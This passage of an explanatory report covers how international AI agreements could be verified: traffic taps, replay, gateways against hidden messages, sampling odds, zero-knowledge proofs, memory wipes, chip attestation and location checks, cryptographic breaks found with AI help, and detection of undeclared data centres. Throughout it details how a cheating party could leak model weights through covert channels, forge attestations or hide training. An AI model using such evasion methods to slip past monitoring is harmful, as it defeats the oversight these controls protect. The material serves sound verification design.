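If the prover sabotaged its own machine to approve a forbidden computation, the verifier's machine would give a different result. If the verifier's machine were rigged to send out a stolen secret, the prover would see that the message wasn't the agreed result. The taps are cross-checked in a similar way. Each would ideally consist of several devices from different makers, which calculate the same hashes and check one another's results. The prover also recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic.

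These comparisons depend on everyone seeing the same data, so both sides need to trust the parts that copy it. The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one continues along both. It contains no circuits or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Other simple optical parts let light through in only one direction, so a cable that sends challenges into the room can't also carry secrets out.

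A message can carry hidden information in its timing or in the light itself, even if its contents are correct. The prover's equipment would therefore resend each outgoing message as new pulses of light. The verifier would get a copy of the new signal to check that the prover hasn't changed the contents.

Replay also needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated for even their owner to trust completely. A small, simple computer would send the chips the question without the prover's answer, then compare the two answers itself. A sabotaged chip couldn't just repeat the prover's answer, because it wouldn't have received it.

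The weak point is that all the machines could make the same mistake. For example, they could all misread an unusual file in the same way and give the same wrong verdict. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made coinciding errors, and the makers of these computers would also work from a single specification. Cankaya recommends avoiding shared code and similar designs as far as possible, though the machines must all follow the same rules closely enough to produce identical results.

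Requiring agreement also lets one faulty machine block a result. The verifier's machine could do this deliberately to leak one bit of information, since whether a result appears can serve as a yes or no. The two sides would need to agree in advance how many faults to allow before investigating.

### A gateway that leaves less room for hidden messages

Hashing the traffic doesn't stop a prover from hiding messages in parts of it that replay can't check. Each packet of data has a header containing reference numbers and other details, some of which the sending computer can choose freely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers from the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, describes a gateway designed to deal with this. All traffic entering or leaving a data centre would pass through the gateway,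 which would hash the contents and overwrite the free parts of the headers.

Some of the replacements have to be random for the network to stay secure. If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them, and the result is random as long as at least one side chose at random. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could otherwise carry a message.

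The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches in replay, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip works at full speed and the prover controls every answer, but it shows why exact replay matters. By comparison, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could send only about 1,000 bits a day by disguising messages as hardware failures.

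The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre, because customers can type almost anything. The group has simulated the gateway in software but hasn't built it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre often carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built devices that clean headers at that higher speed, so reaching it may not be very hard. The group thinks a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

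### How few computations a verifier needs to check

Replaying everything would take about as much computing power as the original work. Random sampling makes the job much smaller. Suppose the verifier replays one computation in 1,000, and a cheat runs 3,000 forbidden ones. Each has a 99.9% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the verifier picks at least one is

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

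A state or company that ran 100 forbidden computations would have a 10% chance of being caught, and one that ran 10,000 would almost certainly be caught.

The verifier can also fix the number of checks instead of the rate. If one computation in 1,000 is forbidden, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden computation, whether the data centre ran a million computations or a trillion. But the number of forbidden computations matters as well as their share. In a data centre that handles 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% is 17 million requests. If only 3,000 of that day's requests were forbidden, the verifier would need to check 17 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

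The better measure depends on the rule. A large training run needs a substantial share of a data centre for weeks, so a few thousand checks a day might well find it. The same checks would be less useful for enforcing a ban on asking a model for help with a biological weapon, because a handful of conversations could do the damage and the checks would probably miss them.

The arithmetic also assumes that replay detects every forbidden computation it checks. If it detected only a random half of them, the chance of catching at least one of 3,000 would fall from 95% to 78%. The verifier could make up for this by checking twice as many computations, but a larger sample would not help if the prover could evade replay every time. Checking more computations also produces more false alarms. At 17 million checks a day, a false alarm rate of one in a million would give the two sides 17 cases to investigate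 every day.

### Proofs instead of replay

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a computation without repeating it or putting its own machines near the data. The prover turns the computation into a very large set of equations and proves that it has numbers that satisfy all of them, while keeping the numbers secret. The verifier checks the proof against the earlier commitments. This confirms that the declared model produced the answer, but doesn't reveal the model's weights or the conversation.

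Most current systems reveal the model's architecture, such as how many layers of calculation it has, because the architecture determines the equations. Cankaya cites a method that reveals only a model's approximate size, but it works on an older type of network used mostly for images. A frontier company might want to keep its architecture secret, so replay in an isolated room could still suit it better.

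The main obstacle is the amount of computing the proofs require. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight language model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya's 2026 draft uses this measurement to work out what a fleet of 200,000 chips could prove while handling 17 billion requests a day.

| Chips making proofs | Share of fleet | Proofs a day | Smallest forbidden share caught with 95% probability |
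|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 110 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% |

With 100 chips, the verifier would probably notice if more than 0.028% of requests, or nearly 5 million a day, were forbidden. Proving one request in 1,000 would take about 158,000 chips, which is most of the fleet. Proofs therefore already look practical for catching large-scale violations, but not for catching a few thousand forbidden requests.

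Cankaya estimates that each proof would cost ten times as much for a model 100 times larger. The estimate assumes that costs keep growing as slowly as they did in zkLLM's tests, which covered models much smaller than frontier models.

Plan A treated zero-knowledge proofs as needing too much computing power for now. One participant questioned this in an online discussion of the paper's technical checks in the summer of 2026. In tests on tiny models, the participant had found that proving a token took more than a million times as long as generating it. Even so, 0.1% of a data centre's computing power could prove one token in a billion. A cheat could then expect to send out about a billion false tokens, or only a few gigabytes, before being caught.

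One of Plan A's authors conceded that the plan had overlooked this because it assumed the prover would need to prove every token. The author had also heard from specialists that each proof would have to cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation, which might take 10,000 times more computation. The participant replied that the prover could commit to the model's intermediate results as it went and then prove only one step.

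But this shortcut showed that the participant's estimate was too low. At each step the model produces one token and perhaps 30 kilobytes of intermediate results, and a cheater could hide information in both. A billion false steps could therefore carry tens of terabytes instead of a few gigabytes. The participant still wasn't too worried. That seems optimistic, since a model with a trillion weights can fit into one terabyte, although a limit on connection speed would slow its transfer.

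Proofs have the same difficulty with rounding as replay. They work naturally with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. Reproducing the rounding exactly makes a proof take more computation, about ten times as much in the participant's tests. Ignoring the rounding leaves small mismatches in which a cheat could hide information. A mistake in the equations could also let a prover prove something false without anyone noticing.

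Most of this work is about running models rather than training them. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that zero-knowledge proofs could also verify frontier training. Regulators now rely on companies to report how much computation they used for it. Earlier systems could prove only single training steps or examples. The new approach doesn't yet cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, a design that DeepSeek and others use for large models.

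### Proving that chips run models and do not train them

Plan A would let most data centres go on serving customers but stop them from training new models, so the verifier only has to tell which of the two the chips are doing. The plan combines memory wipes, replay, limits on communication and, if they become practical, zero-knowledge proofs.

The first step is to unplug the fast cables between racks (the tall cabinets that hold the chips), because training needs these cables far more than running a finished model does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that Google's text traffic in late 2025 was about 20 kilobytes a second for a rack with the power of 100 H100s. Limiting such a rack to 100 kilobytes a second would therefore allow text but not video.

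Replay then restricts what the prover can do with the permitted traffic. If a cheating prover can disguise only 1% of the output as honest mismatches, its usable connection is 100 times slower, so secretly sending one terabyte out of a rack would take 100 times as long.

| Restriction on a rack | Rate available to a cheat | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cables in place | 400 GB a second | 2.5 seconds |
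| Fast cables replaced by ordinary ones | 100 MB a second | 2.8 hours |
| Limit set for text | 100 KB a second | 116 days |
| Same limit, and 1% escapes replay | 1 KB a second | 32 years |
| Same limit, and 0.01% escapes replay | 10 bytes a second | 3,200 years |

If replay failed completely, the transfer would still take 116 days because of the speed limit. If the limit for text failed but ordinary cables stayed in place, replay with a 1% leak would make the transfer take about 12 days. A careful cheat would need less time in both cases, because it could compress its data or use training methods that need less communication.

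Reinforcement learning is a particular problem, because a prover might run the model and score its attempts in the declared data centre and do the rest in a hidden one. The prover would need to get updated models into the declared data centre and useful results out, but might not need much communication between racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the checks prototyped so far would hardly slow this kind of training if 5% of the prover's computing power were hidden, which is a much larger share than is hoped for under Plan A.

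Replay can't do much to limit incoming data, because a verifier can't predict what customers will ask. Memory wipes are more useful. The verifier makes the prover overwrite everything in a rack's memory and then reload only an approved model. At 100 kilobytes a second, a cheating prover could bring in 8.6 gigabytes between daily wipes, which may be enough for part of a new model, but only 30 megabytes between wipes five minutes apart. The wipe has to be very thorough, since a one-gigabyte model would take up only about 0.005% of the memory in a modern rack.

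The verifier could also subtract the computing power or memory that the declared requests needed from what the chips can provide, as with power readings. A lot would be left over, because chips running a language model typically spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. The prover could fill the gap with harmless calculations, but this might slow its service for customers.

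*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that any one of three improvements would make secret training impractical with current methods: wiping memory every few minutes, reducing what escapes replay to below 0.01%, or accounting for more than 95% of the computing power. It estimates that a cheat would then need at least a year to develop a way round the restrictions, but with much less confidence if AI systems were doing the research. The article originally left open whether such checks could be introduced quickly, but a later note says that replay and proof of what is in memory are probably workable.

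Since any one of these might be enough, using several would give the verifier some protection if one turned out to be weak. But speed limits, replay and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on the tap capturing all the traffic, so a hidden connection would defeat all three. A wipe would still clear the memory, but a fast hidden connection could soon refill it. Replacing replay with proofs would better protect the prover's secrets, but the system would still depend just as much on the taps.

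Wipes and capacity accounting add more independence because they draw on different evidence. A tap records what moves through a cable, while a wipe tests what is in memory. Strong physical security would help all the checks, though it need not be perfect. Cankaya thinks jamming and filters could limit hidden radio and power-line signals to about a kilobit a second. At that speed, one terabyte would take more than 250 years to send.

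### Prototypes so far

In its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project said that parts of the equipment for limiting existing data centres to running models were being developed but needed more work. Most published results come from small tests.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has tested memory wipes. In the method that its *Memory Wipes* describes, the verifier sends a starting number, and the prover's machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers stored at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. Amodo's processor could do about 41,000 of the necessary calculations in that time, so the engineers made each number take at least 65,536 calculations to recompute. A machine can therefore answer in time only if it has kept the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else. The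 numbers have to fill all its memory at the same time, or the prover could move a hidden file from one part to another.

The method worked on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, where it overwrote more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of working memory. The memory it left untouched is far more than a verifier could allow in a data centre, although the operating system takes up a larger share of memory on such a small machine. From tests on Nvidia H200 chips, Amodo estimated that wiping one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, excluding disks. Amodo later corrected its first published figures, which had left out part of the security requirement.

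A wipe that takes 43 minutes can't be run every few minutes. Hourly wipes would leave the chips only 17 minutes of each hour to work. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of their time, but would give a cheat a day between wipes to bring in data.

Disks are much slower to wipe. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive could supposedly write 4,000 megabytes a second, but averaged about 160 over the whole disk. At that rate, wiping a system with 15 terabytes of storage would take more than 24 hours. Amodo is looking at wiping several disks at once. One of Plan A's authors has suggested keeping disks out of the racks and reloading approved models from a separate store. This would also avoid the problem of spare disk space that ordinary software can't reach.

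Amodo has also graded progress on the 17 pieces of engineering that Plan A's taps and replay need. *Fides*, an open-source software project, summarises the grades as four active, six not started, seven not on track, and one (memory wipes) uncertain. Those figures add up to 18, so the summary must contain a mistake, but with either total, most of the work was behind or hadn't begun.

*Fides* simulates some of the missing parts in software. In one test, a simulated device repeatedly added a training step to permitted work. Random checks had about a 46% chance of catching it in each period, and more than 99.7% over ten periods. Because the program generates its own activity records, the result supports the sampling arithmetic but doesn't show that a verifier could recognise training in a real data centre.

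Tests on real hardware are under way. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures, so Lucid can't limit the tests to attacks its equipment can withstand. Amodo's account gives no results for either project.

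## Chips and ciphers that several checks rely on

Many checks that could come into use sooner than Cankaya's tap-and-replay system depend on what a chip reports about itself, which that system was designed to avoid. A usage log and a location check, for example, may both rely on the same secret key, manufacturer and mathematics, so they may not be separate evidence.

### How a chip identifies itself

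An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it runs. Digital signatures use a pair of matching numbers called keys. The holder of the private key can sign messages, and anyone with only the public key can check those signatures but can't produce them.

The manufacturer puts a private key into each chip at the factory and designs the hardware so that ordinary software can't read the key. It also signs a certificate, a short file recording that the matching public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. All the manufacturer's certificates trace back to one root key, so a verifier that trusts the root key can check millions of chips it has never seen.

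When the machine starts, it calculates a hash, called the measurement, of the software it loads. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the measurement. Because the number is new each time, the prover can't reuse an old answer. The verifier then checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

Confidential computing uses attestation to hide data even from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts the memory it is working in, so the data centre's staff can't read it. A company could load its model into such a machine and a regulator could load secret test questions, without either seeing the other's data. Each would check the attestation before sending anything.

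A prover that copies the private key out of one chip could write false usage logs in that chip's name and answer location checks for it from another country. It could also pass off an ordinary computer as the sealed one, then collect the regulator's questions or return an invented score. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, the prover could use that one identity for a building full of fake machines. A verifier can limit the damage by keeping a list of chips and investigating any identity that appears twice.

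If a manufacturer colluded with the prover or lost control of its root key, the prover could obtain valid certificates for any number of chips that don't exist. A flaw in the signature scheme would affect every manufacturer using it. In either case, logs, location reports and confidential evaluations would all fail together, so adding more checks of this kind can't raise the chance of detection above the chance that no such failure has occurred.

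In 2025, researchers broke leading confidential-computing products, including Intel's and AMD's. The two companies replied that they hadn't designed the products to resist someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting computers from a cloud provider it trusts to guard the building. It is much less reassuring for an AI verifier, because the prover owns the building and so has physical access to the machines.

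Intel is phasing out SGX in favour of its newer TDX and adding ciphers meant to resist quantum computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Even with these changes, the prover would still have physical possession of the machine.

An attestation also doesn't necessarily identify the machine at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers found that a customer could check one machine and then send data to another, because the protocol establishes what software is running but not where. Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately was among those affected.

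### Where chip location checks stand

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. A cheater can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

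The timing of a reply is evidence of a chip's location only if that chip sent the reply. The method therefore relies on modern AI chips being able to prove their identity cryptographically, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. With a copied or forged key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could reply in place of a chip in China.

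Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly to help customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software uses server data and the delay in the servers' replies to assess where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, half as many as the single fleet in Cankaya's estimates for zero-knowledge proofs. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse to comply.

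Congress may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track their most advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect any have reached a forbidden user. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

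The industry has given mixed accounts of whether the checks would work. In March, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could meet them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review, says that the act would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. Signals are reportedly the hardest of these to evade, and a research centre also found them the cheapest. A sworn statement is only another declaration, although lying in one could bring legal penalties.

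These checks would show where a chip was but not what it was computing, and the act provides no way to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose one next year, which would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

The act also relies heavily on one company. Nvidia makes the chips, certifies their identities and writes the location software, and it has an interest in what the checks find because it has called the diversion of its chips insignificant. The US government can inspect Nvidia and punish it for lying, but China couldn't, so China would have little reason to accept Nvidia's certificates as evidence under a treaty. The United States would have the same problem with certificates from Huawei.

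### What AI found in the ciphers

The security of most digital signatures depends on how hard it is to factor very large numbers, as in RSA, or to solve a problem involving elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

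AI has made it harder to predict how long any of these schemes will last. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. On 30 November, the company published four papers on lattices, based on work by an internal Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it would beat older methods only at sizes far larger than anyone uses.

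The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, assessed the result in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number vastly larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The group expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether that will make the versions in use any easier to break. It advised organisations to continue adopting the new standards.

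Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them much faster.

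On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies issued a separate warning about ciphers already in use. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current systems, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, for the news site The Record, noted that the NSA's guidance lists methods that should be found and removed, but that the agency does not say there that anyone has broken them. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers.

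Neither government has said which ciphers are affected. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The NSA's list includes these curves but not RSA, and the warning mentions no advance in quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary ones. In Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*, the security specialist Ryan Hurst gives a reason for caution, recalling that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 without any confirmed attack. That doesn't explain why the NSA now lists EdDSA, a signature scheme that typically uses a 256-bit curve. Google and Mozilla have also begun moving their browsers away from P-256, so Valsorda's reading seems likely, though nobody has confirmed it.

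Officials reassured the public that criminals probably couldn't exploit the discovery. That doesn't help an AI verifier much, because its most difficult opponent is a state. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced governments could now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system.

It also matters who knows about the weakness. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, unpublished discoveries by both OpenAI and Anthropic led to the warnings. A verifier would have to check both companies, and the US government knows what they found. Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels, but China may know only what is public. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side could know that a signature could be forged while the other still accepted it as proof.

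### What a broken signature scheme would change

If a prover could calculate a private key from the matching public key, it could forge a chip's attestations without touching the chip. If breaking each key cost $10 million, forging reports for 10,000 chips one at a time would cost $100 billion. But the manufacturer's root key also has a public half, and breaking that one key would let the prover certify as many false chips as it liked for $10 million.

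For a single chip, tampering with the hardware could still be cheaper than breaking the cipher. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, estimates that extracting a private key from a TPM, a small security chip found in most computers, costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. A weak cipher in hardware might therefore be safer than a strong one whose key is stored on a disk. That comparison doesn't apply to the root key, which the manufacturer guards, so a prover would have to attack it mathematically.

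The damage would depend on which scheme each manufacturer uses. Intel's attestations have relied on P-256, while AMD and Nvidia have used P-384, a larger curve that the NSA still accepts as a stopgap. If only 256-bit curves were weak, a verifier with evidence from both Intel and AMD machines would lose the Intel evidence but keep AMD's. If an attack worked on all elliptic curves, the verifier would lose both, even though competing companies design the chips separately.

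Chips also check signatures before accepting software. A prover that could forge the manufacturer's signature might install altered firmware (the low-level software that starts a device) on a genuine chip. Hardwareluxx's *Neue KI-Entdeckungen* reports that the NSA is concerned about firmware signatures because the method for checking them may be built into the hardware, where it is hard to replace.

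Some proposed controls would have the same weakness. Ansari describes a design that spreads up to 10,000 tiny locks across an AI chip, each of which checks a signed licence before letting the chip work. The locks would take up less than 1% of the transistors on an H100, and a cheat who disabled a few would still face the rest. But all of them would use elliptic-curve signatures and keep the public key in memory that nobody can change after manufacture, so one forged licence could open them all.

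Hash commitments rest on a different assumption, that nobody can find different data with the same hash. They have no private key to steal or calculate, and a method for breaking elliptic curves doesn't help anyone find such data. Even with such a method, a prover that had committed to last month's network traffic couldn't replace it with more innocent-looking traffic.

In Cankaya's system, the verifier receives signed hashes, so if the signature scheme were broken, it might not be able to tell whether a new hash came from the tap. A cable that both sides guard would help it tell. Hashes that the verifier had already stored would remain useful, and so would old attestations, if the verifier could show that it received them before anyone could forge them. But if a government kept the break secret, the verifier might not know when forgery became possible.

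| Evidence | If elliptic-curve signatures fail | If the hash function fails |
|---|---|---|
| New attestation | The prover can forge it | The prover may be able to substitute other software |
| Hash that the verifier already holds | It still fixes the record | The prover may be able to substitute other data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Depends on the type of proof | The prover may be able to prove something false |
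| Physical inspection | No effect | No effect |

Hash functions can fail too. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, once a standard method. Even a sound hash can reveal a record that is easy to guess. On 29 November, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's forthcoming lattice paper, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title. A computer can hash likely titles until one matches, without breaking the hash function. An entry such as "rack 12, approved model, no faults" would be just as easy to guess. The prover can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

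Switching from replay to zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't necessarily remove the dependence on elliptic curves. Some proof systems use pairing-based cryptography, which is built on special elliptic curves and is on the NSA's list. Other systems rely only on hashes, but their proofs are usually larger.

### Decades of suspicion

Some people distrust P-256 for a reason unrelated to the recent discoveries. The NSA supplied it and several related curves for a US signature standard adopted in 2000. A public procedure generated each curve from a seed, a long number that looked random. The NSA didn't explain where the seeds came from. It could in principle have tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

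This possibility became harder to dismiss in 2013, when leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a different standard, one for generating random numbers. An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but people who searched for the phrase never found it.

The seeds may have come from an ordinary source, such as a random number generator started from a computer's clock. But the NSA gave outsiders no way to check, and in 2023 Valsorda announced a bounty for identifying the source. If 256-bit curves turn out to be weak, the seeds are probably not the cause, since academic cryptographers chose the main curve used in EdDSA.

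The NSA could have avoided the dispute by publishing at the time how it made the seeds. People still distrust the agency, which affects how they read its warnings. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, even though the agency has been the most useful source of technical information about the new discoveries. The experts who know the details are reportedly sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to rely on hints.

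An AI agreement would involve many similar choices, such as the starting numbers for memory wipes and the constants built into a network tap. A rival that found an unexplained number in its own data centres would have more at stake than the NSA's critics did. The two sides can generate such numbers together, as in the proposed gateway for network traffic. This takes almost no effort if they do it at the start.

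### Several suppliers, replaceable ciphers and inspections

Buying equipment from several suppliers protects a verifier against a dishonest manufacturer or a stolen root key. This is affordable for simple devices such as network taps, but much harder for AI chips, which only a few companies can make. Different suppliers also tend to follow the same standards, so a verifier should check which signature scheme each one uses as well as who owns the factory.

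A verifier could require two signatures on every report, based on different mathematics. A forger would then have to break both, provided that the verifier rejects any report with only one. Another option is to use signatures built entirely from hashes. These remove the reliance on elliptic curves or lattices without adding a new assumption, because existing schemes generally rely on a hash function already, to hash the message before signing it.

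Post-quantum signatures are much larger. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 7,856 for the smallest version of NIST's hash-based standard. Even so, 100,000 chips each sending a 7,856-byte signature every hour would produce less than a gigabyte of signatures an hour, which a data centre could easily handle.

The larger expense is replacing hardware that can't make the new signatures. Garrett says that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA with 2,048-bit keys, and that RSA signs much more slowly. The NSA has warned that organisations which buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may face "costly hardware replacement". Replacing AI chips could be enormously expensive, since Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

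Designers can reduce the risk by making ciphers replaceable, which is called cryptographic agility. CIRG recommends both this and having standards bodies approve more varied schemes, even if some are less efficient. But whoever controls the updates could use them to install a weaker cipher. The chip would normally check an update's signature before accepting it, so if the old signature scheme had already been broken, the update might be forged. Technicians might then have to install updates in person while both sides watched.

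Adding a new cipher also isn't enough if devices still accept the old one. Valsorda notes that signatures become safe only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. A verifier would have to choose a date after which it rejected attestations that used the old cipher, and any chips that couldn't switch to the new one would drop out of its records.

Signatures have lagged behind encryption in the move to post-quantum cryptography. In a test of 40 well-known websites that Xataka cites, 37 used post-quantum encryption but none used post-quantum signatures, and 16 signed with P-256. US agencies must protect their most important systems with post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030 and with post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The later date for signatures made sense when forging one seemed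 to require a quantum computer. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, but a forger usually has to break a signature while people still accept it. The extra year is a risk if ordinary computers can already forge signatures.

Physical inspection does not depend on the chipmaker or the cipher. Cankaya treats signing keys and tamper-evident seals as useful but insufficient, and expects cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment. Ansari argues that no device can resist every attack by a state, so the aim should be to make tampering leave evidence, as nuclear inspectors' seals do.

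Inspectors could also check whether a sample of chips is at the reported locations. Suppose a prover declared 50,000 chips at one site, moved 500 of them abroad and forged their replies. If inspectors chose 300 of the declared chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. At ten minutes a chip, including a short test that it wasn't a dummy, the work would take 50 hours.

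The access that inspections require is a greater burden than the hours they take. Inspectors would have to walk among machines that might be serving the armed forces, and the prover might stop work in parts of the building while they were there. Finding an empty slot would show that the location reports were false, but the inspectors would still have to find out where the missing chips had gone.

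## Finding undeclared data centres

The missing chips might be running in a building the prover never declared. Taps, replay and memory wipes can't help find it, because a verifier must know where a data centre is before installing anything there. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they focused more on controlling known data centres than on finding hidden ones. The researchers then examined how small a data centre must be to escape each detection method.

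They measure size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, according to the *FAQ* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI chips and data centres.

The smallest site the verifier has to find depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five months to reach the highest limit, and a site with 100 would reach the lowest in the same time.

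### Four sizes of data centre

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres lists three things to look for in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 100 megawatts and would normally need all three on a large scale. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding such a site would be difficult, though they don't rule it out.

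A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. It still needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

At a site with 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment no longer stands out, because the site can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft could photograph this equipment in more detail, but only from outside, and the host state can close its airspace.

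A test by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, fits this pattern. In a small sample, his program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence, since a program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

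Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

Electricity records might reveal an undeclared data centre even if the site looks ordinary. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing time. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, and so do cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which draw up to 500 megawatts in the United States. The verifier would need the electricity company's cooperation, and a prover could avoid the grid by generating its own power.

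| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Others using as much power | Cost of chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
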